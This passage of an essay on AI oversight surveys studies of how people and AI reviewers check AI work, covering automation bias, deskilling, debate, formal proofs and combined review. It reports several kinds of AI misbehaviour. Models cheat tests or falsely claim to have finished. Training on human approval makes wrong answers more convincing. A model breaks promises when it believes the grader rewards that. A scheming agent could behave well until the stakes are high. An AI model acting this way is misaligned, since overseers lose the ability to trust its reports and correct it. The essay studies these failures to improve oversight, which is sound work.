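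The missing permission check is an error of this kind. An engineer who has worked on medical records would look for a permission check in any function that exports them. An equally good programmer whose background is in video games might understand every line of the code and have no reason to think of the check.

An evaluator may also face an argument that nobody has learned to judge. This has happened in mathematics without any AI. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. The proof used a theory he had developed largely alone. In 2018, after a week of discussions with him in Kyoto, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that the proof had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it, and a journal published the proof in 2021. Other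 mathematicians would have needed months or years to learn the theory, so they mostly had to decide whom to trust.

A proof in Lean avoids this problem, because a program can check each step however strange the ideas are. No such program exists for an argument that a drug trial measured the right outcome or that an AI system is safe.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all lack the same knowledge. Suppose each of five reviewers catches 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, all five miss an error only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Now suppose a fifth of the errors require knowledge that none of them has, and each reviewer catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but about 20% of the errors get past all five.

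### Tasks without clear criteria

Bowkis and colleagues believe that research on AI safety is especially likely to contain errors that every reviewer misses, because it depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Before developers release a new AI agent, they need a realistic estimate of the probability that it is scheming.
2. They can't measure this directly, because they can't safely give the agent a real chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.
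3. Somebody then has to judge how much a result on a substitute reveals about the new agent. This is a fuzzy task, and people are often wrong about it in the same direction.
4. AI agents that learn research from human feedback learn these errors too, and the reviewers who gave the feedback are unlikely to notice them.
5. The estimate can therefore look well supported and be badly wrong, so the developers release an agent that is scheming.

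Such errors can occur without sabotage. Human researchers make them too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research. Apart from the effect of training on approval, AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would think to check the file name.

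Direct evidence for the argument is hard to get, because undetected errors can't be counted. Bowkis and colleagues point instead to visible failures. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not how much of it gets past reviewers, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and so could recognise every false claim.

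The best reply is that science has always had this problem and has usually overcome it. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Reviewers who shared this belief could hardly have caught the error, but Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to drop the idea. By this reasoning, safety researchers don't need to get every judgement right the first time, because later results will correct their mistakes.

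Bowkis and colleagues answer that a physicist could be wrong about the aether for decades without hurting anyone, whereas a wrong safety estimate may lead to the release of a dangerous system before anybody finds the error. This answer is strong for an agent that could cause a catastrophe at its first opportunity, but weaker for the agents that come before it. If developers release a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, a method that underestimates the risk might fail on one that can do only limited damage, and researchers could learn from that. How much they could learn depends on whether the early failures would resemble the later ones. A scheming agent would have a reason to behave well until the stakes were high, so a good record among weaker agents could mislead researchers about agents capable of catastrophe.

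Another option is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might become better at designing them. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because measuring performance on the harder task requires the judgement that people lack.

Researchers can study this indirectly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge and a non-specialist can't, or research that reached a firm result after the model's training data ended. Because someone knows the right answer, an experiment can measure how close people who don't know it get with different kinds of help. Such experiments could show that a method helps a beginner perform as well as an expert, but they couldn't directly show that it helps an expert perform better than all existing experts,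 which judging the most advanced systems would require.

### Losing the skill to check

Using AI can also reduce an evaluator's knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Doctors also need to be able to find growths unaided to notice those the tool misses.

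The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it, but the study was not an experiment and other things changed too. The centres also did 734 colonoscopies with the tool in the second period, so the total rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection with the tool was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. Since such tools usually raise detection, this suggests that workload or a difference in the patients explains at least part of the fall.

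Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers, mostly junior, completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, that half scored 50% on average and the other half 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is the part of programming closest to checking someone else's code. How developers used the assistant also seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code.

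This experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose what they already know. The two studies support different claims, and the evidence is firmer for the claim about learning. That claim may also matter more in the long run, because today's junior developers will have to review AI code in ten years.

Regular practice without AI probably helps people who would otherwise have none, but it may not be enough to maintain their skills. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the tool during the months when their detection rate was lower. If the tool caused the drop, that much practice did not prevent it.

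## Bias and misplaced confidence in the evaluator

An evaluator can read the faulty part, know everything she needs to judge it, notice that something is wrong, and still approve the work. This lowers r in P(catch), the chance that she rejects the work once she has noticed a fault. Causes include automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output), confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from), and anchoring (keeping an estimate too close to a number one has just seen). In a 1974 experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

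Suppose the agent writes in a note on the overnight pull request that it removed the permission check because every function that calls the export already checks permissions. It rates the risk of the change at 2 out of 10. The engineer reads all five callers and finds that four check permissions but the overnight job doesn't. With automation bias, she assumes the agent knows of some other safeguard and approves the change. With confirmation bias, she already thinks the change is safe, so she treats the four callers as confirmation and discounts the fifth because it runs at night. With anchoring, she raises the risk rating only to 4, though she would have chosen 7 if she hadn't seen the agent's rating. Her team asks for a second reviewer at 5 or above, so the change goes through without one.

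Trusting a machine isn't always a bias, since a model that is usually right may be right even when the evaluator doubts it. But an evaluator who always defers to the model catches none of its errors, even if her overall accuracy is high. Studies of checking therefore need to report what people do when the model is wrong.

### What people add to a model's answers

*Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. This was encouraging for assisted checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest that part of the gain arose simply because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

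That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any checking. Suppose a model gets 75% of four-option questions right, and a person knows 20% of the answers, regardless of which ones the model gets right. If she guesses the rest, she gets 40% alone. If she takes the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, she gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. The advantage over the model disappears once the model also correctly answers every question she knows.

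The evidence comes from 399 attempts at factual questions. People whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those whose answer was wrong. Those who sent none did best. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern, so the reanalysis doesn't prove the explanation. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of the original study, where the questions were about stories too long to read in the time allowed and nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

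Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half also read arguments the model had written for both options. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

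People who had not seen the arguments got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who had seen them got 73%. The model was wrong once per person, and the 2025 extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that people reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or 21% of the 192, people had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The arguments for both sides did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

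The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before deciding. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and its answers were right 75% of the time. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group got 73% right and the others 74%, a difference that could be chance. The research questions may have been poor. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

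Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Some increase is reasonable after a search that finds no problem. If a model is right 75% of the time and a search exposes one in five of its wrong answers, finding nothing should raise confidence in an answer from 75% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that people also became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, and a wrong answer can contain many true claims.

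Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten is too few to rely on, but the result suggests that evaluators may lose something by seeing the model's answer first. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. The person would also disagree with 73% of the model's wrong answers. The real benefit would be smaller because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

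These experiments used older models, non-experts and simple kinds of help. Recchia and colleagues say that the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general, and that experts might be less biased.

### Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy

People can also be sure of their verdict when they have hardly tested the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

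Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so confidence was almost useless for detecting mistakes. The time they took was a much better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed.

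Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they just reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own work. A relevant test or question produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the participants failed to see what it meant. Most of these misses therefore came from weak tests rather than from choosing to ignore a known fault, and people who were highly confident had little reason to test further.

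A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure and some defects were far harder to find than others. If the effect is real, one good result from the agent can be enough to restore people's trust.

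A clearer display might improve both an evaluator's confidence and their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The standard display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a list of the task's requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

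| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all verdicts (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The 4-point gain in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct verdicts came from rejecting fewer right answers. With so few people, the study could have missed a real improvement. Still, confidence rose most when people accepted wrong answers, which is when it does the most harm. The green ticks may partly explain this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

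### Training on human approval

Training a model on people's approval can make these mistakes more common. Suppose evaluators approve every right answer and 41% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, they approve about 70% of its answers. Approval would rise to about 82% if the model became right 70% of the time. Training would reward the model equally if it stayed right half the time but its wrong answers became convincing enough for evaluators to approve 65% of them.

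Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models from 2023. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a separate model to predict what people will approve, then rewards the model being trained for high predictions. One of the study's models answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. The team had too few human ratings for the programs, so it rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF.

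| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests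 the flawed reward was the cause.

Later evidence comes from a much stronger model but doesn't involve human judges. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though they needed it to finish a coding task.

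The copy of an early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed would score well. In separate tests of coding style, the model also came to follow the grader's preferences over anyone else's during training. The way it resolved conflicts between users and leadership changed much less, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

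The two studies show that training on approval can make wrong work more convincing to people, and that a more capable model can learn to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Neither study measured whether models from late 2026 mislead human evaluators more than earlier models did.

### How well people and models know when they are wrong

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two abilities involved in judging one's own answers well. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. When a perfectly calibrated person is 80% confident in their answers, 80% of those answers are right. Sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Someone who is right on 80% of questions and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

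The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes people and models as, on average, both overconfident and only modestly able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports on a 2025 study that tested people and four models on tasks such as trivia and a drawing game. Both overestimated how well they would do, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards.

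Some newer models are well calibrated on short questions with fixed options. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two were better calibrated than the human tester, though one person is too few for a reliable comparison. Calibration is much worse on difficult work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving 87 open geometry problems and then try to solve them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it solved 10.3%.

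The Brier score measures the size of such errors as the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of success and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and answering "10%" every time about 0.09. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's stated confidence would have misled an evaluator deciding which attempts to spend time on.

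Agents show the same weakness on ordinary tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs instead of judging whether they had succeeded. What they are asked may matter partly because models favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it came from the user.

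There is therefore no general answer to whether people or models are better at recognising when they are wrong. For oversight, it matters more that both do badly on hard tasks, and that a model's confidence can influence the person checking it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that users overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made users more confident. An evaluator may treat a long, confident explanation as independent support for the answer, even though both come from the same model and may contain the same mistake.

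### Whether awareness helps

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty to display a notice. A notice is easy to ignore, and in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

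Direct tests of whether awareness of automation bias improves checking seem to be lacking, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment knew that the model made mistakes, but researching its wrong answers still left them more confident in those answers. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they missed 26 of the 36 silent defects in the first round.

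Learning about their own mistakes may have helped more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results between rounds, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice could explain some or all of the improvement, since no group continued without seeing its results. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just seen their mistakes.

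A general warning can also make people too suspicious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that systematic overcorrection would also be a bias, and that the law may encourage it by naming only automation bias. A warning that only makes an engineer more willing to reject changes would, like a lower criterion, cause many false alarms for each extra fault she stops. She would probably soon learn to ignore it. A message saying that no test covers the overnight job's exports would be more useful, because she would know which claim still needs evidence.

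## Checking methods that ask less of the human

The engineer knows where to look once she gets a message about the untested export, but she still has to judge the code herself. Other methods give part of the judging to a program or another AI model. Each leaves people with a smaller task, such as reading a definition, settling a dispute or following up an alarm, but the method can fail if they do that task badly.

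### Machine-checked proof

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a program can check each step, and the check doesn't depend on why the writer took it. Suppose a proof has shown that n is even, and that if n is even then n² is even. When the next step concludes that n² is even, the program only has to confirm that the known fact, "n is even", exactly matches the condition. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does this checking. The writer of a proof, human or AI, can use any other software to find it, but the kernel has to accept the finished proof, so nobody needs to trust the writer.

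Writing formal proofs used to take too much labour for routine use. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A person would need nearly 12 years to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and that another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

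The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certification on four findings:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two programs had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Otherwise, AI-written code might prove something easier under the same name.
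4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Using several checkers protects against bugs in the kernel, because a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another with a different author. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, had not seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

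### What people still have to read

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what people intended, so a person has to read it. For the Riemann release, that means reading about twenty lines, which cover the hypothesis and four related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

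The statement makes an exception for 1, where zeta has no value, because every function in Lean needs a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction gives zeta an arbitrary value of about −0.977 at 1. If that value had been 0 and the exception had been missing, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis is true. The first version lacked the exception, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. Loeffler and Stoll published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, so experts had plenty of time to examine it.

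Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but includes zero among the whole numbers, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but people would notice the mistake when nobody could prove it. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

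A correct Lean file can also fail to support the main claim of the paper it accompanies. Xena found that the code didn't state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

Long definitions bring back the reading problem. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures, and its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At a minute a line, checking them would take a person about 93 hours. In November 2026, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the most irregular items on the list.

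The engineer could use the same method on the medical-records service. She might write a rule that the export returns a record only if the requesting clinic holds it, then require a proof that the code obeys the rule. The agent couldn't produce a valid proof after removing the permission check, so she could catch the fault without reading 9,000 lines. But she would have to think of the rule and define what it means for a clinic to hold a record when a patient has moved. A proof can't show whether insurers should have access, and nobody has stated exactly what it means for an AI system to be safe.

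### Combining AI and human reviewers

Most work has no exact specification, so a reviewer has to use judgement. AI reviewers can read far more than people can. The classifier in Anthropic's permission experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If an AI reviewer tends to be less confident when it is wrong, people can concentrate on the cases where it is unsure.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. When its confidence was 62% or less, the researchers replaced its rating with a majority vote of human raters. They did this for 280 sentences, or 15% of the total.

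| Who rated the sentences | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the doubtful 15% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the doubtful sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human ratings for those sentences therefore gained about 30 correct ratings, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

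Showing people only search results and quotations made them more accurate when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect from automation bias.

The 91.3% probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because the raters had practised by then. In a comparison run at the same time, individual raters scored 73.3% on the doubtful sentences with the evidence and 69.3% without it. In a later round, when unassisted raters had become much better, the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

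People also never saw the AI's confident mistakes. The reported percentages imply that the AI rated about 236 sentences wrongly and kept about 125 of them rather than passing them to people. More human effort on the doubtful sentences can't correct those 125 errors.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, had less encouraging results. It used 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, but even the best rule for choosing between the two sources in each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone, because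 the confidence measures did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

People who had help from the AI again did worse on the items it got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people who chose from a list of its suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed. Overall accuracy fell by less than a point, so a team that tracked only the average could easily have missed the larger drop on these items.

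### An AI reviewer that expected few errors

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but its effort can depend on what it is told. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 short financial briefs by another AI model. Each contained nine figures from company filings, and the reviewer could look up the original of any line. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in each of 12 briefs.

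When the reviewer knew that 30% of briefs were faulty, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and nine of the 12 errors got through. It made no lookups for 29 of the 40 briefs. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the nine errors got through only because it hadn't looked up those lines.

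This resembles the low-prevalence effect in people but has a simpler explanation. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it carried an expected penalty of 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes at the stated error rate. At the true rate, the expected penalty was 180 minutes. The reviewer had calculated correctly from a false error rate. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, since seven of the 12 errors still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

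The experiment was small and tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs. Developers could avoid the problem by requiring every lookup regardless of the claimed error rate, but they would still have to know which lookups matter. This requirement is more practical for an AI reviewer than for a person.

Lijo also uses a simple model to show why the cost of finding a fault matters. Suppose a draft is faulty with probability q, a search takes κ minutes on average to find a fault, a repair takes R minutes, and a missed fault costs c minutes later. If the chance of finding the fault is the same in every minute of searching, the probability that it is there and still undetected after V minutes is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile until this falls to

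κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that is about 0.85%. The formula doesn't contain q, so a checker who knows the error rate and minimises total time lets through 0.85% whether the AI gets 30% of drafts wrong or 2%. A better AI saves checking time, but it doesn't reduce the number of faults that reach users until its own error rate drops below 0.85%. Halving the time it takes to find a fault halves the share that gets through. Real checkers rarely know the error rate so well, and a short document can be checked completely, as the reviewer's perfect score at the true rate shows. But the model is still a good reason to invest in tests, sources and clear comparisons as well as more accurate AI.

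### When reviewers share the same mistakes

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults together miss 1% if their misses are independent (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same faults, 10% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, if each misses a share m and φ is the correlation between their misses,

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, and 0.60 between those of two models from different companies. With m = 0.1, these correlations give 4.7% and 6.4%. They come from difficult questions that both people and models often got wrong, so they are only a rough guide to code review. They still suggest that a second AI reviewer adds much less than it would if the two AIs' errors were independent, and that a person can add something even when she is no more accurate than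 the AI.

The same problem arises between a writer and a reviewer. If an agent removes the permission check because it wrongly believes that every caller has one, a copy of the same model may share that belief and accept the explanation. A model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Running the overnight job with a forbidden request is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on what either model believes.

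Developers also use AI judges to measure how good other models are, which reduces the number of human labels needed. A judge might rate 10,000 answers, while people rate 200 of the same answers to estimate how far its ratings are off. If the judge approves 90% of all the answers, but its approval rate on the 200 is eight points higher than the human rate, the corrected estimate is 82%. Having only 200 human labels limits how precise the correction can be.

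*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A team that would otherwise need 1,000 labels would still need at least 500, and the savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better judge available. The result concerns estimates of a model's overall quality, so a weaker judge may still be useful for finding individual faults.

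### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this for AI oversight in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The models search for the flaws, and the person only has to judge the point they disagree on.

This could save a lot of reading. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. If the opposing model can tell at each turn which half of the remaining steps contains the error, ten turns narrow the dispute to a single step. In the overnight pull request, one model might argue that every caller checks permissions, and the other might reply that the overnight job doesn't. The engineer could then find out which is right by reading one function.

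Debate depends on the opponent finding the flaw. A dishonest model could build an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the error, and two copies of a model that share a false belief may never challenge it. The person also has to judge the final point correctly, and a model trained to win may learn which mistakes she tends to make.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. In several conditions, 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each question had one true and one false answer. Some people chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

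| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that condition had about 92 people, so the margin of error is around ten points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people giving up a wrong belief without getting much better at recognising the right answer. The adviser comparison also puts advisers at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned them false answers as well as true ones. A real assistant would usually argue for the answer it had found to be right, and might help more often.

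Voting helped, but discussion after the debate did not. In one condition, accuracy was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy in this experiment. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they were only about 28% of the total. A team could accept those judgements and send the rest to someone with more expertise.

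Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A fully automated debate could therefore make oversight worse, depending on the judge.

Earlier results also varied. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates on contested claims, while AI judges assigned human profiles reached 78.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks where the judge lacks decisive evidence. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI reports on the same sentence, the raters did no better than without help. They may have ignored both reports. The experiment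 allowed no rebuttals, so it tested only the simplest form of debate.

### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer without holding the whole problem in working memory. To judge whether the export is safe, the engineer might ask separately which functions call it, whether each checks permissions, and whether anything can change between the check and the export. Several people can also divide the questions among themselves.

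Errors can build up when the final answer needs every part to be right. If a question splits into 20 parts and people answer each correctly 98% of the time, they get all 20 right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), assuming errors are independent. Somebody also has to choose the parts, and people can still miss a fault between them.

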